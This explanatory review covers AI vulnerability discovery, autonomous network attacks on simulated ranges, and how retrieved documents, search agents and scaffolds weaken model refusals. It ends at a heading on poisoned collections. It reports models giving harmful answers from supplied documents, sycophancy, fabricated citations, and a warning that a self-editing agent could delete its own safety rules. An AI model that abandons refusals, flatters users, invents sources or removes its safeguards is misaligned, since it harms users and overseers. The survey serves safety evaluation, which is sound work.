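In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. People then disagreed about whether the ability came mainly from the model or from the system around it. If it came mainly from the system, anyone with a good system could get similar results from a cheap model.

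### What AISLE tested

AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, a post on the company's blog, Fort describes giving eight inexpensive models a piece of code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, one of Anthropic's showcase discoveries. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

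Each model received the single function that contained the flaw, so it did not have to look for it. It also received a short explanation of what the function does and where its input comes from. The models had no tools and answered in one reply.

A second flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler. Only one model explained it fully, and another explained it partly. Qwen3 32B had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as safe. Fort concludes that no model is best at every security task, and that the lasting advantage lies in the system and the expertise built into it.

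That conclusion suits a company that sells such a system. But Fort published the full transcripts and says plainly that the tests don't show cheap models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

### What the critics said was missing

Critics replied that AISLE had skipped the hardest parts of the job, including finding the right place to look in a large project, which can have hundreds of thousands of files. The code-scanning company Semgrep gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, ordinary tools and the files that contained the two flaws, and none found either flaw. Because the strong models failed as well as the cheap ones, the test is better evidence that isolating the code helps than that expensive models outperform cheap ones.

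Recognising safe code is also hard. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of AISLE's models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. They raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions. A model that called everything unsafe would also have found the original flaw, so the eight-out-of-eight result is much weaker evidence without this second test. The models weren't purely guessing, though, because they also gave the correct reason for the flaw.

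Results on safe code varied too. In another of Fort's tests, GPT-OSS-120b misjudged a harmless snippet that looked dangerous, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly. But the smaller model was wrong all three times on the repaired FreeBSD function.

False alarms matter so much because most code is safe. If a share π of functions contain a flaw, and a model flags a share s of the flawed functions and a share f of the safe ones, the proportion of its reports that are correct is

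s·π / (s·π + f·(1 − π)).

Suppose 10 functions out of 10,000 are flawed. A model that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 10% of the rest produces 999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its reports are correct. If the scaffold then runs a check that removes 99% of the false alarms and keeps every real flaw, about 50% of the remaining reports are correct. This supports Fort's argument that the surrounding system is essential, but his experiment didn't test such a system.

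The critics' remaining point was that Mythos Preview had worked largely unaided and had turned some of the flaws it found into working attacks. Fort's models only discussed how an attack might work. None came up with the key step in Mythos's FreeBSD attack, and nobody tested the alternatives the models proposed.

### HoF-Bench

AISLE followed up with a much larger experiment, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), using 95 publicly disclosed flaws that AISLE's own systems had found in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The researchers ran ten inexpensive models in one fixed scaffold to see how many of the flaws each could find again.

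The scaffold gave the model one to seven files, always including the main file with the flaw. A typical task had about 900 lines of code. The model could report up to five findings. It then went through three rounds of review, and a final reviewer accepted or rejected each finding. In half the runs, a model first wrote a briefing on how the code was used and where an attacker's input could enter.

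Each model made four passes over every task. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the surviving findings without being told which model had written them. A finding counted only if it matched the published flaw in code, cause, attack condition and impact.

The table gives results for seven of the ten models, using the better of the runs with and without the briefing.

| Model | Open-weight? | Price per million input tokens | Flaws found in four passes, out of 95 |
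|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | No | $1.00 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | $0.09 | 62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | $0.75 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | No | $1.50 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Yes | $0.04 | 52 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Yes | $0.03 | 40 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Yes | $0.15 | 38 |

Every model used the same scaffold, so the difference between 38 and 65 comes from the models. Price did not predict the result well. DeepSeek V4 Flash came within three flaws of the best model at less than a tenth of that model's input price.

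Running a model repeatedly was the simplest part of the system and helped most. Four runs found 12 to 20 more flaws than one. The briefing raised the number of successful model-and-flaw pairs from 493 to 514 out of 950, a difference that could be due to chance. Using different models also helped, because they missed different flaws. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

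The study has no false-alarm rate, because every task contained a known flaw and nobody checked the other findings. Simecek and colleagues do report how much a person would have to read. A model produced 3.4 distinct findings for every known flaw it rediscovered, or 4.1 with the briefing. The extra findings may be false alarms or real flaws.

These ratios would probably be far worse in a search of a whole project, where most files have no flaw to rediscover. The models produced between one and two unmatched findings per task. If they did so at the same rate on safe code, scanning half a million lines could return several hundred unmatched findings. This estimate is rough, since files with one serious flaw may well contain other suspicious code.

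HoF-Bench also can't show that cheap models match Mythos Preview, because no frontier model was tested as a detector. AISLE's systems had already found all 95 flaws, so the benchmark leaves out any flaw that only a stronger model would find. All the authors had ties to AISLE, though they released the data and run records for others to check.

The results by programming language suggest that a stronger model would have most to add in C. The median cheap model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript projects, 63% in PHP and 31% in C. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed when given the briefing were in C. FreeBSD and OpenBSD, where Anthropic's showcase flaws had survived for decades, are also written mainly in C.

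### Nine planted flaws and a very small model

A good enough scaffold can make even a tiny model appear to be an expert. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine flaws of different types in it. A pipeline built around a 1.2-billion-parameter model found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop.

The pipeline had several handcrafted parts. One searched the code for suspicious patterns, and another assigned each match to a standard type of flaw. A third ran the program on a prepared set of difficult inputs, while conventional debugging software checked for memory errors.

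The researchers then turned off the handcrafted parts and made the model write its own test inputs. None of these inputs triggered a planted flaw, so the model scored 0 out of 9 by crash verification. It also flagged six lines of code as suspicious. Two of them contained planted flaws, and it correctly named the type of flaw for one.

The fairest comparison is probably 9 with 2, not 0, because the full pipeline got credit for flaws found either by reading the code or by crashing the program, while the 0 includes only crashes. The result also varies by chance, and in other runs the model pointed to between zero and four of the planted flaws.

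The gap is still large, and the breakdown of the nine successes explains it. Seven came from the pattern search and the prepared inputs. Riegler and colleagues credit only one to the model's own reading of the code, and another part of the pipeline also found that one. It would be misleading to report that "a 1.2-billion-parameter model found every flaw", because ordinary software did almost all of the work.

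Running the pipeline with no model would have settled how much the model contributed, but the experiment doesn't include that condition. In the trade-records benchmark described earlier, a script without a language model scored almost as well as two leading models, and the same could be true here.

The perfect score is a poor guide to how the pipeline would do on other software because the team developed the scaffold over five versions using the same nine flaws. An early version reported a false 100% because it read the answers from labels in the program's comments. The team tested only one model, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have needed the handcrafted parts. The researchers accept this and don't claim that systems matter more than models.

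### Searching real software

Systems that have to search real projects for flaws provide better evidence on discovery. The security researcher Niels Provos described one such workflow on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. One model directs the investigation, specialised agents analyse the code, and a shared journal records what they have tried. The workflow tests each suspected flaw by running code, which removes many false alarms.

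Provos first ran the workflow with Anthropic's models, then ran the same workflow with the open-weight GLM 5.1. With GLM, it found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. The two sets of runs had different targets, so they don't show which model is better. GLM used an average of 27 million tokens per run, compared with about 10 million for the Anthropic models, and cost roughly $30, about as much as Sonnet 4.6.

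The system had limits. A smaller Qwen model couldn't run the workflow. In an early test on the OpenBSD flaw, Sonnet identified the problem but didn't prove it, and Provos had to guide Opus 4.6 by hand to confirm it. Provos knew that code unusually well because he had added the flaw to OpenBSD in 1998. He also used the stronger Opus 4.7 to work out how serious GLM's discovery was.

Riegler and colleagues cite an even stronger result from AgentFlow, a system that redesigns its own scaffold as it learns from failed attempts. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the vendor confirmed all ten. The work took 192 graphics processors seven days, so a system can be expensive to run even when its model is cheap.

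*SoK* by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, a different paper from the agent skills survey with the same short title, reviewed the wider evidence up to November 2026. In one October test on a production codebase, 94.5% of the reports from a system using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro were correct. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings from Mythos Preview.

These percentages don't show that DeepSeek's system was better, because they come from different code and count only what each system reported. A system that reports few flaws can be right almost every time and still miss most of the flaws in the code. On code that specialists had examined for years, Lbath and colleagues found expert-level accuracy only in systems restricted to partners, such as Mythos Preview. GLM 5.1's discovery shows that an open-weight model can find a flaw in such code, but one success doesn't show how reliably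 it can do so.

The evidence supports a good part of AISLE's claim about discovery. Cheap and open-weight models in a well-designed system can find serious flaws in real software, and checks that run the code can keep false alarms manageable. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, a cheap model given a detailed prompt and a map of the code nearly matched GPT-5.5. But none of these studies ran a cheap model and Mythos Preview on the same large codebase and compared what each found and missed. The claim that they match is therefore unproven, and the results on C code give some reason to doubt it.

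### Breaking into a network unaided

Besides finding a flaw, someone attacking a company's network has to choose where to go next, recover from failures and combine many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

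Given only a goal and no human guidance, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about as much as one of Provos's investigations with Opus. At that price, an attacker with access to the strongest model would save little by using a cheap one.

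The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' usual protections, and no security team was watching the network. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The result doesn't show that these models could defeat a well-defended company's security.

The HoF-Bench team kept its scaffold fixed, but Mathur's account of the range test gives no details of the scaffold. We can't tell whether all three models used the same one, so the newer models may not account for the whole change. AISI expects that better scaffolding could improve the results further, according to Help Net Security. Still, a scaffold would have to be remarkably good to take a model from never succeeding to succeeding every time. In the controlled comparisons described earlier, switching between working scaffolds moved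 a strong model's score by at most about 28 points.

An all-or-nothing score can also make a moderate improvement look enormous, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, as in the earlier twenty-step example. For the same reason, a cheaper model could suddenly become able to carry out such attacks after a modest gain in reliability.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

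How soon that might happen depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the closed frontier, the strongest models that only their developers can run. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models by release date, so an open-weight model that performs as well as a closed one released four months earlier has a lag of four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made a similar comparison using a combined index from the research group Epoch AI. Lbath and colleagues estimated the lag both on benchmarks and from the first documented uses on real software.

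| Source | What it measures | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | Combined cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented unaided discovery in real software | 10–14 months |

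The last estimate is longer partly because it includes the time someone took to build a system around the model and publish the results. Lbath and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. AISI's figures may also slightly overstate the lag, because it didn't optimise its set-up for the open-weight models. In its internal tests through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The best open-weight models have come close to Mythos Preview on at least one demanding task. On a benchmark of flaws in browser software, Anthropic found that GLM 5.3 built a complete working attack in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The difference could be chance. GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners got access to Mythos. It was the most capable open-weight model that US government evaluators had tested, so its result is weak evidence about the much smaller models in AISLE's experiments.

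Open-weight models have struggled more with long attacks. On the 32-step range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The kind of scaffold that helps with other long tasks might fix the second problem, but AISI didn't test that.

The evidence therefore favours the stronger model for autonomous operation. Better scaffolds may narrow the gap, but none of these experiments shows a cheap model completing an attack like the one on Zero Energy. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI expects that open-weight models could reach comparable ability in 2027. Adding a lag of four to eight months to the December result gives April to August 2027. This estimate is uncertain because AISI measured the lag on easier tests and warns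 that open-weight models may not repeat the frontier's recent jumps on the same schedule.

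## Does a model stay as safe once it is given documents or placed in a scaffold?

The models in AISI's network tests ran without safeguards, but developers train the public versions to refuse dangerous requests. Most benchmarks test this training on the model alone, as Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. They don't show whether the model still refuses when software gives it five documents to summarise or splits the request into parts.

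### Harmful answers from harmless documents

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, once with no documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a BM25 search ranked highest. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged the replies. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them.

To check whether Wikipedia had supplied the dangerous information, the team had two models look for harmful answers in the paragraphs. It called a set of five paragraphs unsafe if both models flagged the same one. By this test, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table shows the percentage of replies that were unsafe for seven of the models.

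| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

When Llama-3-8B was given documents, 81.8% of its unsafe replies followed safe documents. That share is high mainly because nearly all the documents were safe. Unsafe sets of documents were still four times as likely to lead to an unsafe reply. The rise in unsafe replies from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence that harmless documents can weaken a model's refusals.

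An and colleagues read a sample of these replies and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about how police track vehicles into advice on avoiding pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents.

They suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but doesn't prepare it for summarising sources, so it treats the request as an ordinary summary and, once it starts to answer, draws on whatever it knows. This explanation fits their finding that even one paragraph could change a model's behaviour, but they didn't examine the models' internal workings to confirm it.

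Another of their tests complicates the explanation. When they gave Llama-3-8B ordinary factual questions with five irrelevant paragraphs, it answered only 0.3% correctly, so it rarely fell back on its own knowledge. Perhaps a passage has to be on the right topic to make the model do this.

Documents also changed which attacks worked. The team optimised strings of text that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when the prompt contained no documents. Most of these strings failed once documents were added. A safety test without documents can therefore miss weaknesses that appear in a RAG system and find others that don't appear there.

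### What the documents contain

A paragraph that passed An and colleagues' check could still hold part of a harmful answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled more tightly what the documents contained. They had a Claude model use Wikipedia articles to write harmful questions on subjects from fraud to explosives. They then tested five open-weight models on 346 of these questions under four conditions: no documents, an article with at least part of the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

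| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Same topic, no answer | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The article gives the model information it may not have had, so weaker refusals don't explain all of the jump in the second column. On harmless questions, where refusal isn't an issue, the right passage raised these models' scores from 4–10% to over 80%. But harmful replies were also most common in this condition for all five models, according to a majority vote of three judging models.

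Llama and Phi seem to have still refused some harmful questions when given the article. They answered only about 41% of the harmful questions, even though they read harmless passages about as well as the other models.

These results support some explanations better than others:

- **Dangerous content.** Supplying the answer had by far the largest effect, so a model's willingness to pass on what it reads is a real problem.
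- **A related topic.** Articles on the same topic made Qwen clearly more harmful than it was alone, and Phi slightly more. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With related articles, it noted that they lacked the answer and then gave advice anyway. Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed near or below their usual rates.
- **Longer input.** Random articles produced the safest replies, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude that length alone doesn't make models unsafe.
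- **Reading ability.** They had expected models that read better to give more harmful answers. The correlation went the other way (−0.70), but with five models a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

The evidence on length is weaker than it looks. In every condition with documents, the prompt told the model to use only those documents, so it may have declined to answer simply because the articles were irrelevant. The random and related articles also differed in length. In one published example, the random ones came to about 8,300 characters and the related ones to about 33,900.

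An and colleagues found that safe documents made Llama-3-8B much less safe, but in RAG-Safety-Bench related articles had no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model and the choice of questions are both likely reasons. An and colleagues included requests for harmful material, such as a misleading speech, that a model can write without finding any particular fact. RAG-Safety-Bench excludes those requests, as well as related articles that contain even part of the answer. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

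### Refusing and not finding the answer

A model can give a harmless reply because it refuses to help or because it can't find the information. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked Phi-4 about a method of causing fatal accidents without giving it any documents, it declined because the request was harmful. When they gave it random articles about gardening, it replied that the documents didn't mention the subject. Both replies count as safe, but the model could have given a harmful answer in the second case if a better search had found relevant documents.

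Gemma-7B ranked second for safety when An and colleagues tested 11 models with documents, but it looked safe partly because it was bad at using them. On harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied paragraphs, Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often because it wrongly concluded that the answer wasn't there. The other models answered at least 63% correctly and declined fewer than 5%.

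An evaluator can avoid this mistake by supplying the answer and checking whether the model still declines, though the replies can still be hard to classify. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used another model to label the reasons for refusal, and it agreed with human readers about 85% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved replies that first claimed to lack information and then answered the question.

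### Agents that run their own searches

In these experiments, the researchers' software chose the documents. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, instead gave five models search tools and let each model choose when to search. They also tested open-weight versions whose parameters had been edited to suppress refusals. The table shows the percentage of requests refused on SafeArena, a set of harmful tasks, with one of the study's two web agents.

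| Model | Alone | Web search | Web search with a safety prompt | Alone, refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90 | 72 | 82 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 61 | 82 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88 | 57 | 78 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 47 | 67 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 63 | 68 | not tested |

All five models refused less often with web search. On harmful requests, every search agent still refused more often than the edited version of the same model, although Mistral did so by only one point. Yu and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they write that such agents often behave less safely than edited models without retrieval. The claim fits their bias tests better. On one, the edited Llama model refused 74% of requests, compared with 45–50% for the search agents.

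They also conclude that safety prompts don't solve the problem. Their prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. On average, this restored almost two thirds of the lost refusals shown in the table and about 40% of those lost with their other two agents, so a safety prompt is still worth adding.

More or better documents made little further difference. A Llama agent that retrieved one document behaved almost as unsafely as one that retrieved ten in each of four searches. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarise make the model focus on completing the task. Their experiments changed the instructions and the documents together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

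Training an agent only to answer correctly can make it less safe. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the models alone, and up to three times as often after such training. Harmful answers were more common when the agent chose to search, especially if it wrote an unsafe query.

The team then trained agents for safety and accuracy at the same time. On ordinary questions, the agent earned a reward for a correct answer. On harmful requests, it lost points for an unsafe answer and earned one to four points for a safe one, depending on how helpful it was. It also gained or lost points for each search query. This training cut harmful answers by more than 90% in a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. Searching therefore doesn't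 have to make an agent this much less safe, though some of the improvement may not hold under other judges, because the same kind of judging model appears to have set the rewards and scored the final test.

Some agents save notes on past tasks and retrieve them later, which can also make them less safe. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases where harmless notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For example, instructions for lighting something may be fine in one setting and dangerous in a home. Because the notes record how to act, they can lead an agent to go ahead when it should stop.

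### Removing knowledge that a system can look up

If refusals are this fragile, a developer might prefer a model that doesn't know the dangerous facts. Developers can filter those facts out of the training data, or try to remove them after training, which is called unlearning. But a model with a search tool may still be able to find them.

The accounting formula from the retrieval section shows how much this matters. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a dangerous subject, and filtering cuts that to 5%. Suppose also that both versions, when given documents, correctly use 80% of the passages that contain an answer (U = 0.8) and keep 95% of the answers they already had right (r = 0.95). The table shows how many questions each version would answer if it never refused.

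| What the system can search | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 5% |
| Documents that cover 10% of the missing answers | 60% | 12% |
| Documents that cover 70% of the missing answers | 79% | 58% |

Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find or the system builder controls the document collection, and much less when an agent can search the open web for published facts. The example may understate the benefit, because a model with no background in a subject may not understand a specialist text. But RAG-Safety-Bench suggests that this lack of background offers limited protection when an article states the answer plainly. Ministral answered 26% of the harmful questions without the article and 91% with it.

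*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering to remove dangerous biological knowledge. A multi-stage filter usually damaged the models' general knowledge less than a single-stage one, but it removed slightly less of the dangerous knowledge.

Filtering training data is most valuable for open-weight models, because anyone can edit or retrain them, and suppressing a model's refusals doesn't give it facts it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, the model that was hardest to tamper with combined heavy filtering with two kinds of safety training.

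One of those additions, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. A filtered model with circuit breaking also resisted in-context attacks better, which work through material in the prompt. A model needs this kind of protection when it can look up what the filter removed. Evaluators should also test a filtered model with a search tool, since a closed-book test could make the whole system look much safer than it is.

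### A scaffold that changes the question

A scaffold can affect safety scores even without adding documents. Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 directly and in three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a few local tools. In another, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions for separate copies of itself, called workers, and the scaffold combined their replies.

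The tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether the model refused the right requests. On average, 75.9% of direct answers counted as safe, compared with 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% in map-reduce. The drops with ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter, but map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points.

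Much of that drop came from a change in question format. Most of the tests are multiple-choice, and when the model wrote sub-questions for its workers, it usually left out the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but at most five still did when they reached any given worker. The workers answered open questions, and a final call had to match their answers to the original options.

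Gringras then added the answer options back to every worker's prompt and ran five models on 200 of the bias and misconception questions. The models gave 854 safe answers out of 1,000 when asked directly, 681 in ordinary map-reduce and 784 in map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, with 91% recovered for Claude Opus 4.6, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may account for part of the recovery.

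Open questions don't lower safety scores by themselves. In a separate experiment, models scored 5 to 20 points higher on open versions of the bias, misconception and sycophancy questions than on multiple-choice versions. The scoring methods also differed, so the higher scores don't mean the models behaved more safely. Map-reduce probably lowers scores when it splits up a multiple-choice question and then has to turn the workers' replies back into a choice.

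The largest drop was on questions about misconceptions, from 83.5% to 64.2%, and many people would call that a loss of accuracy rather than safety. The score for refusing the right requests rose by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless ones. But the share of harmful requests that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. For someone worried about dangerous answers, that may be the most important change in the study, and it doesn't show in the overall average.

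### Averages that hide opposite changes

The sycophancy results are the clearest example. The table shows the percentage of the time each model resisted the user's opinion. Gemini 3 Pro has no usable sycophancy results.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
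| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The same scaffold made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so, but the average barely changed. The last row would therefore not help a company using Opus.

The sub-questions may explain part of the difference. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 46.0% of cases when it left these details out, close to its direct score, and in 18.7% when it included them. Gringras found this pattern after looking at the results, and the two groups contained different questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the details caused the lower score.

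The critic scaffold also had a larger effect on some bias questions than on average. When the passage supplied with a question gave the answer, the critic lowered the score from 84.9% to 67.9%. When the passage left the answer open, so that "unknown" was correct, it raised the score from 96.8% to 98.6%. In a later test, strongly worded instructions to look for bias made models choose "unknown" more often even when the passage gave the answer. Mildly worded instructions with the same number of model calls had little effect, so the wording mattered more than the extra calls.

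The scoring method can also create false findings. When Gringras detected refusals with a keyword search instead of a judging model, four of five exploratory findings were spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

None of the three scaffolds could search for outside documents, so the small average effects of ReAct and the critic don't contradict the results for search agents. The study didn't test for dangerous capabilities or deception. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still showed a 5.6-point drop when Opus was left out.

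### Searching for safer scaffolds

If the design of a scaffold can lower safety scores, a better design might raise them. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) used an evolutionary method to search for such designs automatically. It generates variations on existing scaffolds, scores them on both safety and ability, and builds on the better ones. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), the method also keeps a variety of designs so that the search doesn't settle on one too early.

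The scaffolds the search found improved safety benchmark scores by 79.4% on average while maintaining or improving ability. This is presumably a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to about 72%. The result is good evidence that placing a model in a scaffold doesn't have to make it less safe. But the search optimised for benchmark scores, and Gringras found that such scores can change with the format of a question. Rosser and Foerster also set out to use the same kind of search to find scaffolds that undermine safety, so that developers could discover them before release.

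A scaffold can look safe by refusing everything or failing its tasks. The search in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) therefore builds only on scaffolds that still complete enough of their tasks, then creates new attacks aimed at the remaining weaknesses. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) runs a separate search for each model and type of work, and scores scaffolds on their resistance to attack and their usefulness. It holds out some tasks for a final test.

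That final test matters because a search can fit a scaffold too closely to the tasks used in the search. *Harmony Harness* (2026) looks for scaffolds that produce working and secure code. A search that rewrote the whole scaffold at once lowered the score from 43.3 to 35.0, while searches that changed its parts separately raised it to 58.3.

An agent that edits its own scaffold could delete the safety rules written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) recommends keeping safeguards in software that the agent can't change and having someone review the new code before it is used.

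## What harm can enter through documents and tools, and what can system design prevent?

A harmless request can still go wrong because of an outdated document, a planted one or a tool that can do more than the job needs. The model's refusals don't help in these cases because the request gives it no reason to refuse.

Suppose Norland, a business customer, emails the online shop from the retrieval section to ask about refunds. An employee tells the company's assistant, "Find Norland's last email and send them the refund limit for Kestrel orders." Each step relies on something that may not deserve trust:

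1. The assistant opens the email. An outsider wrote it, but the model receives it in the same context as the employee's request.
2. It searches the company's files. The policy it finds may be out of date, or someone may have tampered with it. The search also uses the employee's access rights, so it can return documents that Norland shouldn't see.
3. It writes a reply and cites the policy. The employee may assume that the cited page supports the figure.
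4. It sends the reply. If the email tool accepts any address and any attachment, one mistake can send a private file to a stranger.

### Outdated documents

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. They gave models questions the models could already answer, along with one genuine but outdated document. The document made 30% of a Llama model's correct answers wrong, and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, as many retrieval systems do, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

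Giving a model the dates isn't enough to stop it from repeating outdated advice. In one experiment, four models read the same document with two different current dates, one before the advice changed and one after, and their answers barely differed. Once the prompt stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

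Search has a similar weakness. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to the question. It cites a system that tracks document versions and scored 90%, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Ahmed and colleagues ranked newer documents higher, which cut the rate of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour the outdated document. A company that records when each policy expires can remove old versions before the model sees them.

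### Citations that don't support the answer

Legal publishers once advertised research tools with "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though less often than a general-purpose chatbot.

The problem persisted in "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across the systems it audited. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), two such agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Of the two agents, Google's invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

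Mistakes like these can have serious consequences. Times of AI's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let it process & summarize confidential emails* (2026) reports that West Midlands Police in Britain admitted in early 2026 that a flawed piece of intelligence came partly from Microsoft's AI tool. The error may have come from the model itself rather than from a document.

Software can compare every link with a record of the pages the agent opened and delete any link that isn't in the record. This stops invented links, but a real page may still not support the claim. Checking that usually takes a person or another model, though a program can handle simple cases. For the Norland reply, it could reject any refund limit that doesn't appear in the cited policy. The assistant also needs to be able to tell the employee that it found no answer, because otherwise it has to guess.

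### Poisoned collections

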